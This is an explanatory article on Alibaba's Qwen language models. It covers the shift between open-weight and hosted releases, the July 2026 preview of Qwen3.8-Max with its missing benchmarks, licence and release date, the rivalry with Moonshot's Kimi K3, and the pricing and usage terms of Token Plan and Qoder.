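# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max rollout in 2026: a paid preview first, open weights later

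## Qwen's downloadable and paid models before July 2026

On 19 July 2026 the Chinese technology company Alibaba began offering an early version of Qwen3.8-Max, a language model with 2.4 trillion parameters, to paying users of its own products, and promised to release the model for download later. It launched the full commercial version on 3 August. On 12 August it published a reduced version that anyone could download. The Qwen team described this on the code-sharing site GitHub as the first open release of a "Max-class" model.

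Qwen is both Alibaba's family of AI models and the team that builds them. For a year and a half before August 2026, Alibaba had mostly given the smaller models away and sold access to the biggest. The more firmly it had settled into this practice by the summer, the more surprising Qwen3.8-Max was.

### What it means to download a model

A language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The trained values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data, and keep using it after the developer has moved on to something else. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for download, under a licence that may restrict some uses. Alibaba and most newspapers call such models "open source", though the term is loose because Alibaba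 does not publish the training data.

A hosted model stays on its owner's servers. People use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and get an answer back. The owner usually charges by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. The owner can also change the price, alter the model or switch it off, and everything customers send passes through the owner's machines.

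The largest Qwen models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing component sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Their names therefore include two numbers, the total parameters and the active parameters used for each token. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen3.5* that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion, about 4%, are active for any one token. The active parameters largely determine how much computation the model needs, but the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all 397 billion available. The download is 807 gigabytes, which makes the model far too big for an ordinary computer.

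### The free models and the paid ones

Qwen's range of free, downloadable models was widest with Qwen3.5, in early 2026. According to Qwen's release list on GitHub, the team published eight sizes between 16 February and 2 March, from 397 billion parameters down to 0.8 billion, small enough to fit on a phone.

According to a copy of the team's Qwen3.6 page on the site OproAI, all the open-weight models listed on the page came under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work, commercially or not, without paying. It also grants users rights to the contributors' relevant patents. Anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence text and existing notices, and mark the files they have changed. The licence sets no revenue ceiling and doesn't require users to publish their improvements.

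Alibaba's earlier license terms were sometimes stricter. The newsletter article *More, Better Open Source Options* reported that many sizes of Qwen2.5, the 2024 generation, came under Apache 2.0, but that the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter models required special arrangements for commercial use. The 72-billion-parameter model was the largest one available to download in that generation, so Alibaba was already setting tighter terms for its biggest downloadable model in 2024.

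Alibaba's paid Qwen models had two main tiers in 2026, Plus and Max. The model card for the downloadable Qwen3.5-397B-A17B describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version of that model, with extras such as a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Developers who disliked Alibaba's prices could therefore download nearly the same model as Qwen3.5-Plus and find another host, but they didn't have that option with Max.

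### The Max tier, January 2025 to May 2026

The tier began with Qwen2.5-Max, a large mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba launched on 28 January 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Alibaba unveils Qwen 2.5-Max AI model, saying it outperforms DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). A week later, Alibaba (2025) called it the company's "latest proprietary" model.

That same February the Qwen team announced QwQ-Max-Preview, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max. The team had the model write the announcement as a demonstration. It included a promise to release both QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max under the Apache 2.0 license "soon". Neither had been released almost eighteen months later, judging by the team's description of Qwen3.8 as its first open Max-class model. This is a discouraging precedent for the promise Alibaba made in July 2026, and the closest one.

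Qwen3 followed in April 2025, and Alibaba said that all its models were open source, as Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*. On 5 September, the date given in Particle's *Alibaba Debuts Trillion-Parameter Qwen-3-Max-Preview on Cloud and OpenRouter*, Alibaba released Qwen3-Max-Preview only as a hosted model. The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet* noted that in Alibaba's internal tests it beat the company's previous top model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, which was free to download.

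Alibaba released the finished Qwen3-Max less than three weeks after the preview, judging by the date of The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, reported that the model had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. It also reported that the preview had reached third place on Text Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between rival answers, and that the finished version was better at coding and at working as an agent, which means carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools.

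Alibaba previewed the next Max on 20 April 2026, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) reported. Alibaba Cloud's official post, *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, described it as an early look at "our next proprietary model", still under development. The post reported that it scored 9.9 points higher than the cheaper Qwen3.6-Plus on the agent benchmark SkillsBench and 3.8 points higher on another, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some developers still hoped for open weights. In the Hacker News discussion of *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, one reader asked whether the weights would follow, and another, who ran Qwen models on two graphics cards at home, wrote that the open-weight ones were the Qwen models "that actually matter". A few forum comments are weak evidence of what developers in general thought, but they show that the question had come up three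 months before Qwen3.8.

Qwen3.7-Max came a month later, on 20 May, according to TechNode's *Alibaba introduces Qwen3.7-Max as next-gen AI agent model* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* again called the model "proprietary" and offered access by API. The newsletter article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* listed a price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, and described the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Alibaba had disclosed more about Qwen3-Max, including its approximate size and basic design, when it launched that model.

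The table lists the Max models alongside the main downloadable releases. It also includes two hosted models outside the Max tier, with dates from Caixin Global's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026).

| Date | Release | How Alibaba offered it | Weights to download | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Hosted | No | SiliconANGLE |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3 series | Download and hosted | Yes | Ding |
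| 5 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Hosted preview | No | Particle |
| 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Hosted, after the preview | No | The Daily Star |
| 16 February to 2 March 2026 | Qwen3.5, eight sizes up to 397 billion | Download | Yes | Qwen |
| 30 March 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | Hosted | No | Caixin Global |
| 2 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Hosted | No | Caixin Global |
| 16 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Download | Yes | Qwen |
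| 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Hosted preview | No | CnTechPost |
| 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Download | Yes | Qwen |
| 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Hosted | No | TechNode |

Qwen's Max models remained paid-only throughout this period, while its free releases became more limited in 2026. The largest model released for download had 397 billion parameters in February but only 35 billion in April, and the Qwen team's list includes no download for Qwen3.7.

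### The turn of spring 2026

Three of Qwen's leaders left in the same months. Hui Binyuan, who headed its coding work, left for Meta in January, according to *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026). Lin Junyang, the technical lead, resigned on 4 March, and Yu Bowen, head of post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant), left the same day. Lin had run the project since 2022, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026).

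Lin's reasons for leaving are less clear than later commentary suggests. Lu's source blamed Alibaba's habit of setting several teams to compete on the same project. An insider quoted by Li (2026), in *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up*, said that Lin's responsibilities had changed as Qwen grew into a project for the whole group. The explanation relevant to open weights came in April from the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, which reported that senior managers had been pressing Lin about the resources used to train open models, especially after the rival Chinese labs MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models around the lunar new year that beat Qwen at coding. These sources are all anonymous, and their explanations could all be true. The resignations are weaker evidence of a change in policy than Qwen's releases.

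According to Caixin Global, Alibaba set up a technology committee under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, on 8 April. The company also made Zhou Jingren, until then chief technology officer of the cloud division, chief AI architect and head of the unit that builds its large models. Lin had reported to Zhou since 2022, so the Financial Times somewhat overstated the break when it presented Zhou as a business veteran brought in to make money from the models. The bigger structural change may have come on 16 March, when Alibaba created Alibaba Token Hub, a group directly under Wu. According to Digitimes, it combined the model laboratory, the business that sells access to models and the apps built on them.

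Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni, a closed model that handles text, images, sound and video, on 30 March. The later *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) says the model has hundreds of billions of parameters and was trained on over 100 million hours of audio and video, but Alibaba did not release the weights. Qwen3.6-Plus followed on 2 April. In *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, Ding (2026) called it the company's third proprietary model in three days, counting an upgraded image generator. Ding connected the releases to weakness in Alibaba's e-commerce business and to price rises of up to 34% for its cloud and storage services.

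Qwen3.5-Plus was a hosted version of a model anyone could download, but Qwen3.6-Plus was available only as a paid model, as the Max tier above it already was. The largest Qwen3.6 model to appear on the team's release list has 35 billion parameters.

The Financial Times report gave a motive for this. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the paper that Lin's team had been "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source", which brought the cloud business no value, and that Zhou would align the models with the company's revenue goals. The Financial Times also pointed to agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. Alibaba sells those tokens when it hosts the model, so it had more reason to keep a strong agent model to itself. It had aimed Qwen3.6-Plus at agent work and would do the same with Qwen3.7-Max.

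Alibaba declined to comment to the Financial Times, but Wu had already told staff in an email on 5 March, which both Lu and Li reported, that the company would keep to its open-source strategy. Alibaba Cloud's press release for Qwen3.6-Plus, *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), promised the community selected models "in developer-friendly sizes". Its technical post, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, said that smaller variants would follow "in the coming days", and they came out on 16 and 22 April.

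Alibaba gave away models of 27 and 35 billion parameters and charged for everything larger. This was consistent with both its promise and the Financial Times report, whose source had said that Alibaba would go on publishing advanced open models "in some areas". Developers who wanted their own copy of a model near the top of the range lost out.

### Tsai's case for giving models away

Two months before the closed releases, Alibaba's chairman and co-founder, Joe Tsai, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai why free models made business sense. Alibaba's summary, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), reports his argument that a company which only develops models has trouble earning anything from those it gives away, while a "full-stack" company, one that also owns data centres and applications, can earn money elsewhere. Developers who take the free model need computers to adapt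 and run it, and Alibaba rents out computers. "Our Qwen model is open source, but we also run our cloud business," Tsai told the panel.

Evidence supports parts of Tsai's account. Alibaba reported that cloud revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025 and that its AI-related revenue had at least doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row. It also claimed over a billion downloads of Qwen models and more than 200,000 models that other people had built from them. Roughly as Tsai described, the Financial Times found that most of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue came from leasing graphics processors, the chips that run these models. Selling access to the models brought in little revenue, at low margins.

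Downloading Qwen does not necessarily lead people to rent Alibaba's cloud services. Apache 2.0 does not require anyone to run Qwen on Alibaba's machines, and the growth figures do not separate customers who came for Qwen from those who simply needed processors. Alibaba led in downloads but not in the AI cloud market, where the downloads were supposed to bring it customers. Lu compared the download numbers with estimates from the market research firm IDC, which put Alibaba Cloud's share of China's AI cloud market at 27% in the first half of 2025 and that of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, at 49.2%. Qwen was also missing from the top of the weekly usage rankings on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, in the week after Qwen3.5 first came out.

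By Tsai's logic, Alibaba should gain more from giving away its large models than its small ones, provided it can win the hosting. A small model can run on a laptop, so its user may never rent a server. A very large one needs data-centre hardware that few developers own, so publishing its weights should send more developers to a cloud company, though perhaps to one of Alibaba's competitors. Through June 2026, however, Alibaba was publishing the weights of its smaller models and withholding those of its larger ones.

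### What a developer could expect in early July 2026

Based on the previous four generations, anyone planning around the next Max model would have expected a hosted model, available through Alibaba Cloud and priced per token at roughly the same rates as Qwen3.7-Max. A preview might come first, as with Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Alibaba would probably publish benchmark scores with it, since it had claimed results for both of those previews from the start. It might well keep the parameter count secret.

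There was little reason to expect open weights. The promise of February 2025 had lapsed, and the Qwen team had added nothing to its list since 22 April. Like Qwen3.7-Max, its cheaper companion Qwen3.7-Plus had closed weights when it came out on 1 June, according to *Qwen3.7 Plus* in the ApX model database. On 3 July, Tongyi Lab's newsletter, *The Tongyi Weekly* (2026), was still pointing readers to a version of Qwen3.6-27B that outside developers had compressed to run on limited hardware.

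Competition gave Alibaba a reason to release the next Max's weights. In June the Italian site AI-Radar reviewed recent releases from China's main labs and found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and others had all published weights for their newest models, leaving Qwen as the only major one that had not. Withholding weights could hurt Alibaba's reputation for open models and, by Tsai's argument, cost it some cloud business. But Alibaba had not publicly suggested that the next Max would be open, and a team that needed weights in early July would have been sensible to build on Qwen3.6-27B or a rival's model.

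## The announcement of 19 July 2026 and what it left out

Alibaba faced more competition in mid-July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max two or three days later. The company gave the model's size, ranked it second in the world and promised to release the weights, but left out most of what developers would need to check the ranking or plan for the release.

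### Kimi K3 and the Shanghai conference

Reports give different dates for K3's launch. Feng (2026), in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*, put it on Thursday 16 July, while Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) put it on Friday 17 July. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) appeared on Thursday evening in New York, when it was Friday morning in Beijing, so the two dates may describe the same launch in different time zones.

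The more important confusion is between the launch and the release of the weights. From the first day, people could use K3 through Moonshot AI's apps and API, but they couldn't download it. Moonshot promised the full weights "by July 27, 2026" in its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3* (2026), had a countdown to that date, and 1,821 people were waiting there with seven hours to go. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as Chang (2026) confirmed in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

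Many articles called Kimi K3 open source well before the public could download it. *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) did so on 17 July, and Feng did so two days later. When Alibaba made its announcement, neither model was available for public download, but Moonshot had given a date for K3 that was eight days away.

The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on 17 July. Zhang reported that more than 1,100 companies took part and that the organisers counted over 260 large models debuting there. The number of competing launches may help explain why Alibaba led its announcement with the model's size and rank.

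### What Alibaba disclosed

The Qwen team announced the model in a post on X on Sunday 19 July. Feng reported in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post that the team called it "one of the most powerful models available today" and "second only to Fable 5". Claude Fable 5 was then the most capable model that the American company Anthropic had widely released.

Alibaba Cloud (阿里云) was more careful in its Chinese announcement, *阿里Token Plan个人版发布，Qwen3.8-Max预览版同步上线*, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn reposted. The company wrote that Qwen3.8-Max was "possibly" the most powerful model apart from Fable 5. By Monday afternoon the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 was reporting, in *異動股丨阿里升半成 推旗艦模型Qwen3.8 Max預覽版*, that the model's strength rivalled Fable 5's, a stronger claim than Alibaba Cloud's hedged claim to second place.

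Alibaba disclosed only a few other details. Qwen3.8-Max had 2.4 trillion parameters. It accepted images, video and documents as well as text, and Qwen developer Shuai Bai called it the team's first multimodal model above a trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. Alibaba expected it to beat Qwen3.7-Max, especially at coding, data analysis and office work. Alibaba said open weights would come "soon". In the Chinese announcement, Alibaba Cloud promised them for the finished version rather than the preview.

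Alibaba offered qwen3.8-max-preview at a tenth of the standard rate in three of its paid products: Token Plan, a monthly subscription to Qwen and other models for use inside coding and agent tools; Qoder, an AI coding product; and QoderWork, its counterpart for office work. Alibaba Cloud also mentioned free access through the Qwen app for PCs, which Feng and The Decoder left out. Alibaba Cloud's Chinese announcement was mainly about a new version of Token Plan for individuals, with early access to Qwen3.8-Max as the attraction, so Alibaba was using the model to sell subscriptions from the first day.

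Alibaba Cloud gave no context length in that announcement, and neither did the first news reports. The one-million-token figure in later descriptions comes from the full release on 3 August. Moonshot had stated a one-million-token context for K3 on launch day. Developers need to know the context length to judge whether a large codebase or a long set of contracts will fit into a single request.

### No scores for a model ranked second

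SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it’s second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that the announcement also left out benchmark results, a model card, the number of active parameters, the licence and a date for the weights. Two days later Alibaba still hadn't provided details of the architecture, training data, benchmarks or release schedule, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026).

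Alibaba announced the Qwen3.8-Max preview without benchmark scores, which help developers decide whether a new model is worth testing against the one they already use. Scores from a model's own maker need some caution because the maker picks the tests, but outsiders can try to reproduce them. Alibaba had published a full set with Qwen3.7-Max in May. SiliconANGLE cited that model's score of 56.6 on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Alibaba had also claimed results for its two earlier Max previews, so Qwen3.8-Max's preview status doesn't explain the missing scores.

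Alibaba described the model as "continuously evolving", so a score from 19 July might have been out of date within weeks. That is a better excuse for leaving out scores, but it applies equally to the ranking, which Alibaba published.

The ranking was also more ambitious than it may look, because it placed Qwen3.8-Max above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as every other model except Fable 5. Moonshot had admitted that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the ranking implied that Qwen3.8-Max was better than K3 too. Moonshot had published comparisons with named rivals, while Alibaba hadn't published even a task-by-task comparison with Qwen3.7-Max.

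In a model card, a developer explains what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. Engineers take recommended settings from it, and a company's legal and security staff can use it to decide whether employees may try the model on real data. Without one, they had to rely on a social media post and what they could learn by using the preview.

### What 2.4 trillion parameters did and didn't tell a developer

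The total parameter count is mainly useful for estimating how much memory a model needs, but the estimate also depends on how many bits each parameter takes up. K3's weights came to 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The 807-gigabyte download of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B works out at about 16 bits. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would need about 1.3 terabytes at the first density and 4.9 terabytes at the second. The parameter count was the only technical figure Alibaba had given, and it left anyone pricing hardware for the model in late July with an almost fourfold range of memory estimates.

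The number of active parameters affects how fast a server can answer and what a hosting company has to charge. If Qwen3.8-Max activated the same share of its parameters as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, about 4%, it would use roughly 100 billion for each token. Moonshot's K3 is much sparser, with each token passing through 16 of its 896 experts, or less than 2%. A similar design would put Qwen3.8-Max nearer 50 billion, including the parameters that every token uses, and would roughly halve the computation per token.

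By early August, a figure of 95 billion active parameters was circulating. *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), by the Italian technology firm noze, treated it as an outside estimate because Alibaba hadn't disclosed it, but the online reference note *Qwen 3.8* (2026) listed it as published. The note called the active count "the conspicuous gap in July".

The announcement also left out architectural details that matter most to the people who write the software for running models. Alibaba didn't say whether Qwen3.8-Max would run on existing Qwen code or need something new. Moonshot's K3 had a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it, and Moonshot said at launch that it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to get their software ready. *Qwen 3.8* later reported that Alibaba's model builds on the Qwen3.5 architecture. Knowing this in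 July would have given hosting companies a better idea of how much work they faced.

### A promise without a licence, a date or a price

The licence determines who may use the weights commercially and on what terms. Alibaba had set stricter terms than Apache 2.0 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so developers couldn't assume that it would use Apache 2.0 for a model more than thirty times that size. The licence mattered most to companies that hoped to host Qwen3.8-Max for paying customers, because they would be competing with Alibaba Cloud.

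Alibaba also hadn't said whether it would release the whole model. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported in *国产大模型密集上新 阿里港股一度涨超5%* (2026) that Alibaba had promised to open the weights completely. Alibaba Cloud had not said "completely" in its Chinese announcement, and the version released on 12 August was reduced.

A release date lets a company decide when to reserve servers and whether to wait for a model or build on another one now. Alibaba instead said "soon", as it had in February 2025 about QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max, whose weights it never released. Other developers released weights with their models that summer. The AI company Poolside published Laguna S 2.1 on 21 July and put the weights on Hugging Face the same day under the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, as noze pointed out. DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731 with downloadable weights under the permissive MIT licence.

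K3 is the closest comparison, because Moonshot also offered a model of more than two trillion parameters on its own service before releasing the weights. Moonshot named a release date and was still the only source of the model for ten or eleven days. Alibaba could have done the same unless it didn't yet know when the weights would be ready, or hadn't settled what to release. In July, Qwen3.8-Max had no release date for its weights, no licence and no model card. Noze allowed that every lab has constraints that outsiders can't see, but argued that people can plan around a promise of openness only once it comes with all three.

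The price was also unclear. The discount applied to Credits, the units in which Alibaba meters use of its subscriptions, and Alibaba had not announced a standard price per token for Qwen3.8-Max. Subscribers could work out how far a monthly allowance would go, but for a company planning to build the model into its own product, the nearest guide to the cost of each customer's requests was the price of Qwen3.7-Max.

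### First reactions

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose as much as 5.6%, to HK$118.9, on Monday 20 July after the announcement, according to 信報財經新聞. *Alibaba s'invite parmi les pionniers de l'IA avec son modèle Qwen3.8 Max* (McCabe, 2026) reported a gain of 3.7% over the day. Part of the rise was due to a general recovery after K3 had set off a worldwide fall in AI shares on the Friday. The Hang Seng index was up 510 points, about 2%, by midday on Monday.

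McCabe also quoted Alicia Yap, an analyst at Citi, who thought that success would take immense resources and loyal paying customers, and that companies with their own chips, cloud, models and applications might be best placed. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had made a similar case in Dubai. This argument is about Alibaba's business and does not depend on whether Qwen3.8-Max was the second-best model in the world or the fifth.

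Some of the Chinese trade press was delighted. In *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Max预览版，编码能力仅次于Fable 5*, published on the site IT168, 李 (2026) wrote that Alibaba had done something big and that users could now have a 2.4-trillion-parameter model for the price of a cup of milk tea. Eastmoney described the promised weights as the flagship line's return to open source after two closed generations, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7. That is loosely true of the largest Qwen models, since Alibaba had released the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but the Max tier had never been open.

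The Decoder suspected that Alibaba wanted to interrupt K3's momentum. Until K3's weights came out, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own app or API, which helped the start-up turn interest into customers. Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June and was preparing to go public. TechNode reported on 20 July that demand for K3 had overwhelmed Moonshot's capacity and that the company had suspended new consumer subscriptions.

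The timing fits The Decoder's explanation, but Alibaba can't have built a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in three days. At most, K3 affected when Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max and what it promised. Alibaba also had a stake in Moonshot, as 信報財經新聞 noted, so it stood to gain from K3's success.

Other journalists noted the lack of evidence. Hsiao (2026), in *Alibaba pitches Qwen3.8 Max as 'second only to Fable 5'*, said in the headline that the company had no benchmarks to prove the claim. Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, wrote that Alibaba had "shown no proof". SiliconANGLE reported that no independent leaderboard had scored the model.

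Some of the figures that circulated with the news belonged to Qwen3.7-Max, including a score of 56.6 on the Intelligence Index and a position well down the LMArena leaderboard, which is based on people's votes and had Fable 5 in first place. SiliconANGLE attributed both to the older model, but a reader who mistook them for Qwen3.8-Max results would have concluded that independent testers had already contradicted Alibaba, when they hadn't yet tested the new model.

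## What the preview cost, what its terms allowed and what developers could test

In July, developers who wanted to know how good Qwen3.8-Max was had to try it themselves, because Alibaba had published no benchmark scores. From 19 July to 3 August they could do so cheaply, and at some hours for almost nothing. But Token Plan's terms didn't allow scripts, which testers normally need to measure a model. Alibaba could also change the model at any time.

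### Access through Token Plan and Qoder

A Token Plan subscriber pays a monthly fee for an allowance of Credits and gets an API key, which works like a password. The subscriber enters the key and one of Alibaba's web addresses in a coding tool to connect it to Alibaba's servers. The servers accept requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so many existing tools work with them. In June 2026, *AI token subscriptions*, on Alibaba's international model-access site, Qwen Cloud, listed Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, OpenCode, Kilo Code and several others. Developers could therefore use Alibaba's model in tools made by its rivals Anthropic (Claude Code) and OpenAI (Codex).

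On 19 July, Alibaba's documentation didn't yet list the preview among the models that Token Plan supported, according to *Qwen 3.8 Max Benchmark*, a Trilogy AI newsletter article based on tests run that day. The preview worked anyway, and the international service's catalogue listed it as qwen3.8-max-preview.

In June, a seat on the international Team Edition cost $30 a month for 25,000 Credits, $100 for 100,000 or $200 for 250,000. Each Credit cost a third less with the $200 seat than with the $30 one. Trilogy AI found the same prices on 19 July. Noqta's *Qwen3.8-Max Is Live* (2026) listed $20, $75 and $200 on 3 August, so either Alibaba had cut two of the prices or Noqta had them wrong.

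Individual subscribers' allowances are less clear. Noqta listed plans at $6 for 700 Credits, $18 for 3,000 and $68 for 12,000. As monthly totals, these would be far worse value than a Team seat. However, Noqta mentioned a five-hour limit on the cheapest plan, so the figures may be five-hour caps. Alibaba removed a weekly cap from the Personal Edition on 22 September, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of that edition. Individuals trying the preview in July therefore probably had a short-term limit as well as a monthly allowance.

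Qoder sold subscriptions with its own Credits. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Coding Assistant Lingma* (2026) describes Credits in Qoder's Chinese edition as a measure of the computing resources a task uses. Qoder was also listed as accepting a Token Plan key, so a developer could pay for the preview in Qoder with either kind of Credit. The two kinds are not interchangeable, and 300 Qoder Credits buy a different amount of work than 300 Token Plan Credits.

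### A discount on an unpublished rate

Alibaba calculates the Token Plan Credits for each request from the model, the number of tokens, the thinking mode and any tools the model calls. In Qwen Cloud's example for the older Qwen3.6-Plus, a request with 8,349 new input tokens, 40,794 cached tokens (text the server had already processed and could reuse) and 573 output tokens cost about 3.18 Credits. That is roughly 0.4 cents on a $30 seat, which would cover about 7,900 such requests a month. By these figures, an output token cost six times as much as a new input token and sixty times as much as a cached one. The low rate for cached tokens matters to anyone using a coding agent, because the agent resends the conversation so far at every step.

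Alibaba hadn't published a similar breakdown for the Qwen3.8-Max preview. "A tenth of the standard rate" meant a tenth of the Credits the model would otherwise have used, but outsiders didn't know how many Credits that was. If the standard rate was ten times that of Qwen3.6-Plus, for instance, the discounted preview used as many Credits as Qwen3.6-Plus. Without a price per token, outsiders also couldn't convert the discount into dollars.

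Subscribers could estimate the rate from their own bills. According to Alibaba Cloud's international Team terms in force in June, the billing page showed a subscriber's usage of a model, the coefficient applied and the Credits deducted. A developer could run a typical task, look up the charge and work out how many such tasks the allowance would cover. But they had to subscribe first, and Alibaba Cloud's *Token Plan FAQ* rules out a free trial.

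### Qoder's prices by day and by night

Qoder disclosed more about its discount. It scales the Credits for each job by a multiplier, which was normally 0.5 for the preview. During the promotion, the multiplier fell to 0.05 from 08:00 to 22:00 Beijing time (UTC+8) and to 0.01 from 22:00 to 08:00. These rates applied every day until 10:00 on 3 August.

A job that used 100 Credits at a multiplier of 1 would normally have used 50 with this model, but discounts cut that to 5 during the day and 1 at night. New Qoder users also got a 14-day trial with 300 Credits, and the discounts applied to it automatically.

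| Rate for the preview in Qoder | Multiplier | Cost of the example job | Such jobs in a 300-Credit trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 50 Credits | 6 |
| 08:00 to 22:00 (UTC+8) | 0.05 | 5 Credits | 60 |
| 22:00 to 08:00 (UTC+8) | 0.01 | 1 Credit | 300 |

The trial started when a user first logged in, so anyone who joined after 20 July would have had some of the trial left when the discount ended. Free users who had finished the trial or used up its Credits got no discount.

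The cheap hours suited American developers better than Chinese ones. In summer, Beijing's night rate ran from 07:00 to 17:00 on the US west coast and from 10:00 to 20:00 on the east coast. It began at 15:00 in Britain and 16:00 in central Europe. A programmer working ordinary hours in San Francisco paid a fifth of what one working ordinary hours in Beijing paid for the same job. Qoder presented the night rate as a way to use computers that would otherwise have been less busy.

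Large jobs could save much less than the advertised 98%, because Qoder's "Experts" mode and some of an agent's calls to other models stayed at their regular rates. Suppose that a fifth of the example job went to such calls, at a multiplier of 1. The job would then have cost 60 Credits at the standard rate, 20 for the other models and 40 for Qwen3.8-Max. At night, the Qwen3.8-Max charge would have fallen to 0.8 Credits while the charge for the other models stayed at 20, for a total saving of about 65%. Users who wanted the full discount had to check the breakdown of their Credits and avoid features that called other models.

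Noqta reported that Token Plan had the same night rate, one-fiftieth of the standard rate. Qoder's promotion covered "all Qoder family products", but its product list omitted QoderWork, so it isn't clear whether QoderWork users got the night rate.

### No scripts, no product backends and few refunds

In May, Qwen Cloud's *FAQ* barred Token Plan subscribers from using their keys in automated scripts or application backends, the parts of a product that run on a company's servers. Alibaba could suspend the subscription or revoke the key of anyone who did so. The June terms were the same. On 19 July, Trilogy AI found that the Team Edition could be used only through interactive tools.

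Under these rules, a developer could open Claude Code and ask the preview to rewrite part of a program, even if the agent took dozens of steps on its own. A shop could not have its website send customers' questions to the preview, and a script that reviewed every code change overnight would also have broken the rules. The Personal Edition's November terms are more explicit than the earlier international ones: they forbid "any non-interactive batch call scenarios" but count calls that a user starts interactively within a tool as normal use.

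When a Team subscriber ran out of Credits, the service stopped until the next billing month instead of switching to per-token billing. To resume sooner, the customer had to upgrade or buy a shared package, which cost $700 for 625,000 Credits. An individual programmer could tolerate that interruption, but it would usually be unacceptable for a product with its own customers.

Alibaba gave no refunds on the international Team Edition in June, and subscribers couldn't cancel after buying. In China, the November terms let a team return unused seats, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of the Team Edition, but individual subscribers couldn't cancel. The sums were small, but anyone who bought a month of Token Plan on 1 August to try the discounted preview got only two days of it.

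### What Alibaba could do with users' code

The Team Edition came with a fairly clear promise not to train models on subscribers' conversations. Alibaba stated this for international subscribers in May and June, and Trilogy AI found it in the Team terms on 19 July. Qwen Cloud's *Token Plan* advertises it alongside the seats as "No training on your data", and Alibaba Cloud made the same promise to Chinese teams in November. A company that used Team seats for the preview could reasonably rely on that promise.

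Individual subscribers had less protection, at least by November. Under the Personal Edition's terms at that time, Alibaba would use their prompts and the model's responses for "service improvement and model optimization". Subscribers could stop sharing new data by no longer using the service, but they could not withdraw data that Alibaba already had permission to use.

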